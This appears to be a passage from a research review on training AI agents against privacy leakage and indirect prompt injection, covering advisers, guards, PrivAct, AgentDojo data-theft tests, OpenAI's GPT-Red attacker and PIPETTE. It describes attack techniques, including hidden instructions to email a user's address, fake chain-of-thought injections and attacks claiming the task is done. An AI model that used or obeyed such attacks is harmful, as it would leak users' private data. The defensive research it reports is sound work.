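General safety training didn't prevent privacy leaks. In the adviser role, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to avoid harmful content protected 51.2% of private items from the ordinary attacker, while the standard version protected 66.2%.

### Training on the turn before the leak

Wen and colleagues trained the adviser on conversations in which it had failed. They left the agent's own weights alone.

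1. They ran 15 scenarios 20 times each with the strategic attacks and collected conversations that ended in a leak.
2. They found the first message that leaked a private item and removed it, along with the advice that came just before it.
3. The adviser wrote new advice for the same moment.
4. The agent read the advice and took one action.
5. A program scored what the agent shared, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring advice more likely.

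In Emily's case, the saved conversation would stop after the coordinator's request. The advice "send what he needs for the event" might lead the agent to include the grades, while "send the shifts and decline to give the grades" would earn the full reward. The researchers discarded conversations in which the agent had leaked something before anyone asked for it, because these don't test how the agent handles a request.

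The reward counts only one action, so advice that delays a leak until the next message gets the same score as advice that prevents it.

For comparison, the researchers trained a guard to correctly allow or block the message at the point where the conversation was cut, and had a language model improve the privacy prompt using failed conversations. They then searched again for attacks on the improved defences, and also tested each defence in 100 new scenarios.

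| Defence | PP under attack, before improvement | PP under attack, after | PP in new scenarios, after | HS in new scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy prompt | 11.8% | 55.1% | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Guard (Qwen3-4B) | 14.6% | 50.3% | 83.6% | 69.0% |
| Adviser (Qwen3-4B) | 32.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% | 80.6% |

The rise from 32.3% to 79.5% is strong evidence for training on attacks, because the trained adviser faced attacks developed after its training. The agent's helpfulness under attack fell only from 90.6% to 84.5%. A determined attacker still obtained about one private item in five.

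That attack test used the same 15 scenarios as the training. The 94.2% result comes from new scenarios, but apparently with ordinary attackers, since an undefended agent protected 36.8% of items there, about the same as against ordinary attackers in the first test. The paper reports no test that combines new scenarios with newly developed attacks. An agent in real use would face both, and could protect well under 94% of items.

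The trained adviser's advantage over the improved prompt also depends on the agent's model. In the new scenarios, an agent running on Qwen3-32B protected 75.0% of private items with the improved prompt and 89.9% with the adviser. With the stronger GPT-4.1, the prompt did slightly better on both privacy (96.2% against 95.2%) and helpfulness (91.2% against 90.0%). The paper reports the adviser's largest benefit for the weakest agent, GPT-4.1-nano, but the three scores for that agent are identical to those from a different experiment in the paper, which may be a copying error.

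A developer with a capable agent and no persistent attackers may gain little from training an adviser. But the improved prompt did much worse under strategic attack, because it had become a list of prohibitions based on past failures, and new tactics got around them.

### Why the trained guard became less helpful

Training raised the guard's privacy preservation in the original scenarios from 42.3% to 80.2%, but lowered helpfulness from 83.1% to 70.7%. In the new scenarios, helpfulness fell from 79.3% to 69.0%.

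The guard can only allow or block a whole message. If Jane's agent writes a reply with the shifts and the grades, a correct guard blocks it. The agent then receives an error that mentions a privacy violation but doesn't identify the grades as the cause. Wen and colleagues found that agents often sent another version, got blocked again and eventually shared nothing. With the trained guard, the weakest agent, GPT-4.1-nano, passed on only 49.6% of shareable items.

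The guard also learned less about privacy from the reward than its correct decisions might suggest, because it has to recognise only one private item in a message to block it correctly. In one example, the guard's reasoning left unresolved whether a supposedly masked home address was sensitive, but it still correctly blocked the message because the message also contained a credit score. An attacker who asked for the address alone might have succeeded.

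### Training the agent on preferences

An adviser adds an extra model call whenever new material arrives. *PrivAct* instead changes the weights of the models that write the reply, so that they respond discreetly by default. It trains mainly on ordinary user instructions from PrivacyLens, without an attacker. In one example, a user asks an agent for news of a community, and the agent also has access to a member's confidential plans.

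The system has three agents that work in sequence. The first drafts a reply, the second criticises it and the third revises it. In training, each agent produces four versions of its output for every input it receives, giving 64 final replies per case. A judge model scores the final replies, and each criticism gets the average score of the revisions based on it. These scores determine the preference pairs used to train the critic and the reviser.

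The reward depends on *L*, the fraction of private items that a reply leaks, and *H*, its helpfulness from 0 to 1:

$$R(L,H)=\begin{cases}-\min(L^{\alpha}+H^{\beta}+b_1,\;1) & \text{if } L>0\\[4pt] b_2+(1-b_2)H^{\beta} & \text{if } L=0\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, *α* is 0.5 and *β* is 2. *b*<sub>1</sub> shifts the penalty for leaking, and *b*<sub>2</sub> shifts the base reward for not leaking. With *b*<sub>1</sub> at 0 and *b*<sub>2</sub> at 0.3, a reply without leaks scores 1 if it is perfectly helpful and 0.3 if it is useless. A reply that leaks one of four private items scores −1 if it is perfectly helpful and −0.5 if it is useless. Helpfulness lowers the score of a leaking reply, which stops the model from trading a small leak for a large gain in helpfulness.

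The reviser's preference pairs only separate replies that score at least 0.5 from those that score less, so every leaking reply goes into the rejected group, whatever its exact penalty. Which leak-free replies reach 0.5 depends on *b*<sub>2</sub>. If the judge's four helpfulness grades correspond to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the formula gives the cut-offs in this table, which also shows the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B.

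| *b*<sub>2</sub> | Lowest grade that counts as a good reply | Replies that leak | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | | 9.7% | 0.71 |
| 0 | Excellent | 12.1% | 0.82 |
| 0.3 | Good | 9.6% | 0.78 |
| 0.45 | Unsatisfactory | 6.3% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 4.5% | 0.64 |

At 0.5, even a useless reply counts as good if it leaks nothing, and the system becomes less helpful than it was before training. At 0, training makes the system more helpful but slightly increases leakage. A developer can choose a value in between, and at 0.45 the system is more helpful and leaks less than before training.

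The paper's headline figure, a reduction in leakage of up to 12.32%, is in percentage points. It compares the trained Mistral-7B system, which leaked in 11.4% of replies, with an untrained multi-agent system that filters private information, which leaked in 23.7%. Mistral-7B with no privacy measures leaked in 20.0% of replies, which is less than the untrained filtering system and 8.6 points more than the trained one.

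The choice of judge also affects this result. The figures above use Mistral-7B as the judge. When GPT-4o judged the same outputs, the headline system's leakage fell from 28.8% to 21.0% after training, but its average helpfulness also fell, from 0.71 to 0.47. Under Mistral-7B, helpfulness had risen slightly. The paper describes the two judges' results as consistent, which is fair for leakage but not for this system's helpfulness.

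These figures are also averages over single replies. When the trained Llama system, with *b*<sub>2</sub> at 0.45, generated ten replies for each of 99 test cases, it leaked at least once in 32% of cases, down from 41%. Someone who can repeat a request would therefore succeed far more often than the 6.3% average. In a small adversarial test, where an attacker tries to combine harmless-looking answers into a secret, the share of scenarios with both a useful answer and a protected secret rose from 42.4% to 46.3% at best.

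### Training the agent on human judgements

Tamber and colleagues object to the labels that *PrivAct* learned from. A language model had labeled which items in PrivacyLens were private, and it sometimes included information the user had asked the agent to send. In one case, a user wants to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The labels mark her available dates and her questions for the doctor as private, so an agent could score well only by ignoring her request.

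The researchers' own dataset, PrivacyAlign, has 3,516 human annotations. Each scenario includes a user's instruction, the agent's search results and some stored memories. The researchers kept only scenarios in which a simple agent leaked. In one, an aid worker asks for an email to a logistics officer listing households that need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. The database also contains medical notes on malnourished children. All three annotators preferred a response that left out the notes to one that included them.

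The annotations then help score new responses during reinforcement learning. The agent writes four responses to a scenario. A frozen copy of the same model reads the annotators' labels and explanations for the two original responses, then compares the new ones in pairs, scoring each pair from −2 to 2. A response's reward is its average margin over the other three, before any deduction for being too short.

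The human notes make a large difference to this judge, since using the untrained model as the judge without them made the agent worse. Notes also made stronger judges more consistent, raising average agreement on leaks between pairs of four leading models from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.71.

Tamber and colleagues counted how often responses to 200 test scenarios leaked private information, omitted something the task needed, or did neither (a "clean" response). None of the prompts in this table included extra privacy instructions.

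| Model | Leaks | Omissions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| After training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 63.0% | 49.4% | 18.9% |
| After training | 40.8% | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| After training | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

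Training cut leaks by a third to a half, mostly without a large increase in omissions. But about half the responses still left out something important, and more than two-thirds had at least one kind of failure. GPT-5.5 did far better without this training, and an added privacy instruction reduced its leaks to 14.5%. The scenarios were chosen to cause leaks, so all these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

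The benefit of human judgements over a reward based on word matching is less certain. Tamber and colleagues also trained the three models with the method from *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025), which checks responses for listed words and phrases. Nemotron's clean rate was 21.9% with this method, well below the 32.6% with human judgements. For the two Qwen models, the gap was only about three percentage points, or roughly six of the 200 scenarios. The two methods also used different training data, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

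On PrivacyLens, which the models had not trained on, leakage fell from 49.3% to 38.3% for Nemotron but by only about two points for each Qwen model. All three became more helpful. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, cut leakage in a related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, from 56.6% to 47.1%, a larger reduction than either Qwen model showed.

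Comparing such figures across papers is risky, even when they use the same benchmark. *PrivAct* reports 13.9% leakage for its untrained Qwen3-4B system, about a quarter of the starting rate in *It Takes Two*. The papers use different set-ups, so the change within each study is more informative than the final rate.

Tamber and colleagues warn that their agents may still fail against adversarial prompts. Contextual privacy norms may also be too narrow a goal when the other party wants to exploit the user. A buyer's agent, for example, might reveal that its user urgently needs a car. No ordinary privacy norm forbids mentioning this, but the seller can use it to hold out for a higher price. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents for such situations, where a strategic opponent probes for anything it can use against the user.

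## Results for data theft through hidden instructions

Training agents to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, has worked well in recent experiments. In the best results, training reduced how often agents followed planted instructions from a large share of tests to a few percent, and the agents remained about as good at their ordinary work. Most of these experiments mix data theft with other attacker goals, such as fraudulent payments, so their attack success rates don't measure privacy leakage alone.

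### Why the agent should carry on

Suppose Nadia asks her AI assistant to read her choir's newsletter and put the next rehearsal in her calendar. Someone has added a line to the newsletter, in white letters on a white background, telling AI agents to email the reader's home address to a stranger. Nadia can't see the line, but her assistant reads it.

| What the assistant does | Does the attack succeed? | Does Nadia get what she asked for? |
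|---|---|---|
| Adds the rehearsal and sends her address | Yes | Yes |
| Sends her address and stops | Yes | No |
| Refuses to go on | No | No |
| Adds the rehearsal and sends nothing | No | Yes |

Only the last response is right. A chatbot can refuse when a user asks for something harmful, but He and colleagues point out that refusing doesn't work here, because the request is legitimate and the newsletter also contains the date Nadia needs. The assistant has to use the information and ignore the instruction. If it gave up whenever it read something suspicious, anyone could stop it from working by planting a suspicious sentence.

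This is difficult for a language model because it receives Nadia's request and the newsletter as one sequence of text. Labels can mark where each part came from, but the model still has to learn to act on them, which is the purpose of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy.

The table also illustrates the usual measures. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that fall in the first two rows. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody has planted instructions. Utility under attack is the share it completes when somebody has, but researchers differ on which outcomes to count. He et al. count both rows in which Nadia gets her rehearsal date, while the AgentDojo benchmark counts only the row in which her address also stays private.

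### How often simple attacks steal personal data

AgentDojo is a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent uses mock tools for email, banking, travel and messaging. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo's banking section to measure theft of personal data. The benchmark's existing leak tests covered only data in material the attacker controlled. Alizadeh and colleagues instead planted instructions for the agent to email an outsider the data it had seen while working, such as the user's account balance or address.

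The tests covered six models on 16 banking tasks, without any added defence. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most models and 40% of the time against Llama-4 (17B). Most models also completed fewer of the user's tasks under attack, with drops of 15 to 50 percentage points.

These averages combine four versions of the attack, which had very different results. When the instruction asked for personal details but no password, the attack succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama-4. When it asked only for a password, it failed every time against every model except Llama-4. Even if the other three versions had never worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its average would be 23%. A model can therefore have a modest average and still almost always leak the kinds of data it hasn't learned to protect.

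Alizadeh and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the models to withhold passwords in particular. But when instructed to give a password and one other detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo still revealed the password in three of the 16 tasks, and Llama-4 did so in two. When instructed to give a password and two other details, some models that had withheld the password in the simpler tests revealed it.

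The researchers then wrote 32 more banking tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time. It tended to work better when the user had asked for account information or help with authorisation than when they wanted to transfer money. A planted request to look something up and send it on stands out less when the agent is already looking things up.

The larger set of tasks also made some defences look worse. Repeating the user's request after every tool call reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o to zero on the original 16 tasks, but was less protective on all 48. A filter that scanned the tool results for attacks remained effective, but it stopped the agent from completing many tasks.

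These results are a useful baseline, although the models are old and the attacks were crude. The attacker used a fixed message. Just addressing the model and the user by their correct names in that message raised the success rate from 12.7% to 16.8%, and using wrong names lowered it slightly. Alizadeh and colleagues did not train any of the models to resist these attacks.

### Early work at Google and OpenAI

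Google DeepMind (2025) describes a case much like Nadia's, in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and one of them contains hidden instructions to share private data or misuse the agent's permissions. The company built a suite of attacks that adapt to the model, ran it continuously against successive versions of Gemini, and used the results to make the model more resistant. He et al. cite this as an industry example of combining automated red-teaming with adversarial training.

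OpenAI did something similar for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can view web pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker to find weaknesses, so that the company could fix them before criminals used them.

Neither company considered the problem solved. Writing for Google's security team, Gavish (2026) warned in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that developers cannot solve it once and move on, because agents keep gaining new abilities and reading new kinds of content.

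### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's next, much larger attacker, which started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was then trained to attack other models. The training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models, making it the largest safety training run publicly described at the time. OpenAI keeps the attacker for internal use.

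GPT-Red learned through self-play against separate target models. Each round has seven steps.

1. The system selects a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a target model to do it.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of one tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as posting a secret key to a web address.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads what happened and revises it. Only the version it finally submits counts.
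4. Programs and judge models check that the attack obeys the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The target does the task with the submitted attack in place.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieved its goal. The target earns one for resisting it and completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 3 makes the attacker stronger than one that writes many separate attempts. In a test that gave both attackers the same number of queries, the one that could learn from each failure succeeded more often than the one that started afresh every time, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also writes programs to test many versions of an attack at once.

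The rules in step 4 keep the attacks realistic. For example, GPT-Red may change one search result, but not the search tool or the user's instruction files. The system can also limit an attack's length or require it to match the normal format of a tool result. When GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must still contain the facts the user needs. Without these rules, GPT-Red could win by doing things no outsider can do, and the target would train on situations that never occur.

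GPT-Red still has some advantages over most real attackers. It usually sees the user's latest message, and it sometimes sees everything the target did after reading the attack, along with the probabilities the target assigned to its words.

### Why GPT-Red trains against many targets

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. Liu and colleagues saw the same problem when their attacker faced a target that never changed. To address this, OpenAI used many targets with different weaknesses, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

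In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that worked on each model against the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each target's particular weaknesses.

Competition also led to more complicated attacks. At first the attacker mostly told the target to ignore its instructions. Later it learned to plant a fake chain of thought, which is text that imitates the private reasoning the target writes before it acts. The target then mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. In one simulated case, a model read a search result containing a fake chain of thought and ran a command that sent out user data.

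In a controlled experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three kinds of attacker. One was a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, another was a fixed model that could test and revise its attacks, and the third learned through self-play. The model became more robust, and did so faster, when trained against the self-play attacker. But the experiment used direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the chatbot as a user or developer, so it doesn't show how much self-play helps against planted instructions.

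### How well GPT-Red attacks

The best comparison with people uses scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, in which contestants planted instructions for agents to read. Wallace and colleagues removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had one attempt and better when it could test its attacks on the target, but GPT-Red did best. The researchers note that people may still invent kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

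In another test, which covered only data theft, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Both could use what they learned in one scenario in the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. This shows that GPT-Red is good at stealing data, but not how well the later GPT-5.6 resists, because the target was a small version of GPT-5.4.

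### Results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. To make the test harder than the training, the researchers ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each main area, such as web search, and left out all attacks on coding agents.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Where the attack appears | Result |
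|---|---|---|
| Strongest GPT-Red attacks, held-out datasets and coding tasks | Mostly in tool results and files | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition scenarios | In tool results | Attack success below 4% |
| Human attacks from the competition | In tool results | None succeeded, after a person corrected one grading error |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | In the chat | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

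The first two rows differ because the attacks were chosen differently. The model resisted just over half of a set of attacks that the researchers already knew to be strong, whereas GPT-Red had to find new attacks in the competition scenarios. Neither figure estimates how often an agent would fail in ordinary use. Grading errors and ambiguous cases also keep some scores below 100%.

Training on weak attacks and testing on strong ones is a stricter test than splitting the attacks at random. But both sets came from the same attacker, so they may share a style. The human-written attacks are a better check on that, although people wrote them against earlier models and could not revise them for GPT-5.6.

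The success rate below 4% may also understate GPT-5.6's vulnerability, because GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5 and some of its failures may be due to the unfamiliar target. However, GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks during the exercise, and OpenAI switched off the extra protections that surround the model in its products. Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker who made 25 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

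The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is for one difficult type of attack and is measured against a much older model. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, so the improvement reflects several generations of work. A closer comparison is with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model from four months earlier. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct attacks (The Hacker News, 2026).

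Training on GPT-Red's attacks probably helped, given the size of the improvement, but these results don't show how much. GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many other ways, and Wallace and colleagues give no results for a version trained without the attacks. They say they tested for over-refusal but don't give a figure.

The reported results don't include a separate rate for data theft. Some of the sample attacks listed by The Hacker News steal cloud credentials, forward secret keys or copy an internal directory, while others send payments to the wrong account or turn off two-factor authentication. A model could be very good at refusing to run a strange program but less good at protecting an address.

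### When more successful attacks make worse training data

GPT-Red relies on many targets to keep its attacks varied. PIPETTE, the method by He and colleagues, instead rewards the attacker directly for finding new strategies. It also works with much smaller models, and they explain in more detail what each part of the training contributes.

The researchers' comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer suggests why variety matters. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the 560 training tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, the agent's worst-case attack success rate, meaning the highest rate among three attacks it had not trained on, was 47.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's attacks.

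The gap was much smaller in the other three comparisons, but an attacker's success rate is clearly a poor guide to how much a model will learn from its attacks. He and colleagues think both attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete.

Both attackers already had some protection against repetition, but it targeted surface features of the text. PISmith encourages less predictable wording, and does so less once its attacks start to succeed. RL-Hammer can reward attacks whose words or embeddings differ from one another, but its attacker learned to earn this reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

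### Rewarding new strategies

To recognise a new strategy, PIPETTE has to separate how an attack works from what it asks for. Two attacks can share a strategy even if one asks for a bank transfer and the other for a calendar entry. A small language model therefore reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out the details of the task. The system turns these descriptions into embeddings and looks for a small set of basic strategies that can account for them all:

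$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{2}\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

Each column of *X* is the embedding of one description, and each of the 32 columns of *D* is a basic strategy. The numbers in *Γ* specify how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term is small when the mixtures reproduce the descriptions accurately. The second term adds up the sizes of the numbers in *Γ*, so it favours explaining each attack with only a few strategies. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two terms. This technique is called sparse dictionary learning, and *D* is the dictionary.

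When the attacker produces a new successful attack, the system finds the closest strategies in the dictionary. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the attack. Rescaling the rating to run from 0 to 1 gives the explainability score, ES. The coverage reward is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi_{\text{attacker}}\,(1-\text{ES})$$

where Φ<sub>attacker</sub> is again 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack that repeats a known strategy in new words has an ES near 1 and earns almost no coverage reward. One that the dictionary can't explain has an ES near 0 and earns almost the full reward. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense.

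The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps. Without this, the attacker could find one new strategy and collect the reward for it indefinitely. Old strategies stay in the records, so the attacker can't go back to them either.

The coverage reward counts half as much as the success reward, and the system compares each reward separately within a group of six attempts. When all six succeed, the success reward is the same for every attempt and gives the model nothing to learn from, but the coverage reward is still highest for the attempt that used the least familiar strategy.

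To check whether this produced more variety, He and colleagues measured how well the strategies in each attacker's collection explained a separate set of attacks called ChatInject, which imitate the markers that separate speakers in a model's input. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. On Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stopped improving or fell after early training. These scores depend on a language model's ratings, which the researchers have not checked against human judgements.

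The agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were also harder to attack successfully. The table gives the worst-case attack success rate for each combination of training method and attack set.

| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
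| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks gave the best result in every row, but their variety may not be the only reason. PIPETTE attacked 12 tasks in each training step, while each of the other attackers attacked only four. In 250 steps, PIPETTE therefore made 3,000 selections from the task set, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. It also collected more successful attacks, with 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. He et al. acknowledge these differences and don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the gap.

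### Showing the agent which words went wrong

Supervised training gave the lowest attack success rates in that table but hurt performance on ordinary tasks the most. The usual reinforcement learning reward gives a refusal the same score as a data theft.

PIPETTE's own defensive training adds two things to that reward. The agent first learns to check, before acting, whether the material it has just read contains an instruction and whether every action it plans serves the user's request. It may use facts from outside material for the user's task, but it may not take on a new task because that material tells it to. A judge model scores whether the agent's reasoning includes these checks.

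The other addition is a signal for each token. During training, the developers know exactly what they planted, so they can give the model a hint that will not exist in real use. They take the reply that the agent wrote without any hint and calculate how probable each token would have been under two different hints. The safe hint tells the model to ignore the planted text, and the unsafe hint tells it to obey. The signal for token *y<sub>j</sub>* is

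$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^{+},y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^{-},y_{<j})}$$

where *H′* is everything the agent has read, including the attack, and *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the safe and unsafe hints. The result is positive for tokens that belong to the user's task and negative for tokens that belong to the attacker's.

Suppose Nadia's assistant adds the rehearsal to her calendar and then emails her address. The token that starts the calendar entry might have a probability of 0.6 under the safe hint and 0.2 under the unsafe one, for a signal of 1.10. The token that starts the email might have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.6, for a signal of −3.40. PIPETTE subtracts the average signal (taken as zero here), limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the score for the whole attempt. If that score were −0.58, the calendar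 token would get −0.47 and the email token −0.78. Training would still discourage the whole attempt, but the theft more than the useful part.

If only the safe hint were used, the signal could also reflect effects of the hint's format, such as making the model end its reasoning early. Both hints have the same format, so comparing them should largely cancel these effects.

He and colleagues tested these additions one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using ChatInject attacks.

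| Training on PIPETTE's attacks | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.57% | 45.48% | 59.79% |
| With the two checks | 2.38% | 56.90% | 60.82% |
| With the two checks and the token signal | 1.43% | 58.10% | 64.95% |

Most of the protection against these attacks came from ordinary reinforcement learning on a good set of attacks. The checks mainly helped the agent finish the user's task when an attack was present. The token signal had its largest effect on ordinary tasks, though the difference was four tasks out of 97.

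### Effects on ordinary tasks

The next table gives each agent's benign utility on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

| Training method | Attack set | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| Supervised | RL-Hammer | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| Supervised | PISmith | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| Supervised | PIPETTE | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| Reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 54.64% | 29.90% |
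| Reinforcement learning | PISmith | 60.82% | 25.77% |
| Reinforcement learning | PIPETTE | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| Full PIPETTE training | PIPETTE | 64.95% | 41.24% |

Full PIPETTE training produced a gain over the untrained agents of one task for Llama and three for Qwen. These gains are too small to show that PIPETTE makes agents better at their work, but every other combination caused some loss.

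The choice of attacks mattered here too. With supervised training, replacing RL-Hammer's attacks with PIPETTE's almost doubled the Llama agent's benign utility, from 15.46% to 29.90%. This may be because an agent that has seen only a few attack strategies learns to avoid anything resembling them, including harmless text.

The larger models completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks after PIPETTE training. Qwen3.6-27B went from completing 93.81% of them to 92.78%, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, went from 50.52% to 49.48%.

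PIPETTE also did well compared with defences that leave the model unchanged. The results are averages over five kinds of fixed attack on Qwen3-4B, each tested with 420 combinations of user task and attacker's goal.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29% | 44.48% | 61.86% |
| Repeating the user's request | 17.10% | 49.14% | 60.82% |
| PromptGuard filter | 10.29% | 25.52% | 63.92% |
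| PIGuard filter | 3.33% | 33.76% | 63.92% |
| CaMeL | 1.71% | 37.05% | 57.73% |
| PIPETTE | 0.48% | 57.86% | 64.95% |

The filters hardly affect ordinary work, but they throw away a whole document when they detect an attack. In Nadia's case, this would protect her address but leave her calendar empty. CaMeL has one model plan the agent's actions from the user's request alone, while another model with no access to tools reads the outside material. This design is very hard to hijack, but it makes it difficult for the agent to respond to what it finds. PIPETTE needs no extra model while the agent runs, and the added reasoning changed the average time for a Qwen3-4B task by less than a second.

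### Attacks that adapt to the trained agent

Fixed attacks are no longer a demanding test of trained agents. Training Qwen3.6-27B with either PIPETTE or SecOPD, another training method, reduced the average attack success rate on AgentDojo to about 0.5%. The two methods differed only when an attacker could keep revising the attack.

He et al. used two programs to search for attacks. TAP explores rewrites of an attack as a branching tree and drops the poor branches. A genetic search keeps a varied population of attacks and alters them to make new ones. Each program was allowed about 250 attempts per task and stopped at the first success.

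| Agent | Defence | TAP success | Genetic search success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

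OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to rank instructions by their source, yet the genetic search succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks. After PIPETTE training, the search succeeded on four.

The undefended Llama agent was much harder to attack than the larger models, probably in part because it often failed to complete any task, including the attacker's. Its low starting rate also raises doubts about the older attack sets. After reinforcement learning on them, the Llama agent's worst-case rate was 25.0% or 27.5%, higher than the 17.5% that the genetic search achieved against the undefended agent. However, the worst-case figures also include ChatInject, and there is no result for the undefended agent on the same 40 tasks, so it is unclear whether that training made the agent safer or more vulnerable.

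With PIPETTE, the Qwen3.6-27B agent completed 87.5% of users' tasks during the TAP search and 90.0% during the genetic search, down from 97.5% without a defence. With SecOPD, it completed 95.0% and 92.5%, but more attacks succeeded than with PIPETTE.

With only 40 tasks, the difference between a rate of 2.5% and one of 5% is a single task. The researchers chose tasks on which fixed attacks had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B agent. That makes the tasks a reasonable stress test, but the rates don't apply to AgentDojo as a whole. The researchers report no adaptive result for Qwen3-4B after full PIPETTE training, even though the choice of attack set had mattered most for that model.

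The models that wrote and judged the attacks had only four billion parameters each. GPT-Red started from a frontier model and was trained specifically to write attacks. Nobody has published a test of an agent trained with PIPETTE against GPT-Red or any attacker of similar strength.

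## Leaks that the training does not prevent

Training on leaking prompts makes a model less likely to reveal private data, but it doesn't remove the data. A model can pass its developers' tests and still have phone numbers stored in its weights, fail against a kind of attack nobody tried, or copy a secret into its reasoning while leaving it out of its final answer. Measures that remove the data or restrict where it can go protect better against these leaks, though they have drawbacks too.

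### Refusing is different from deleting

Suppose a plumber posted his mobile number on a local forum, and a language model memorised the page. Developers then train the model to decline when someone asks for the number, which makes a refusal the most probable reply to such questions. The number is still in the weights, and the model may output it in response to a prompt that looks nothing like a question about the plumber.

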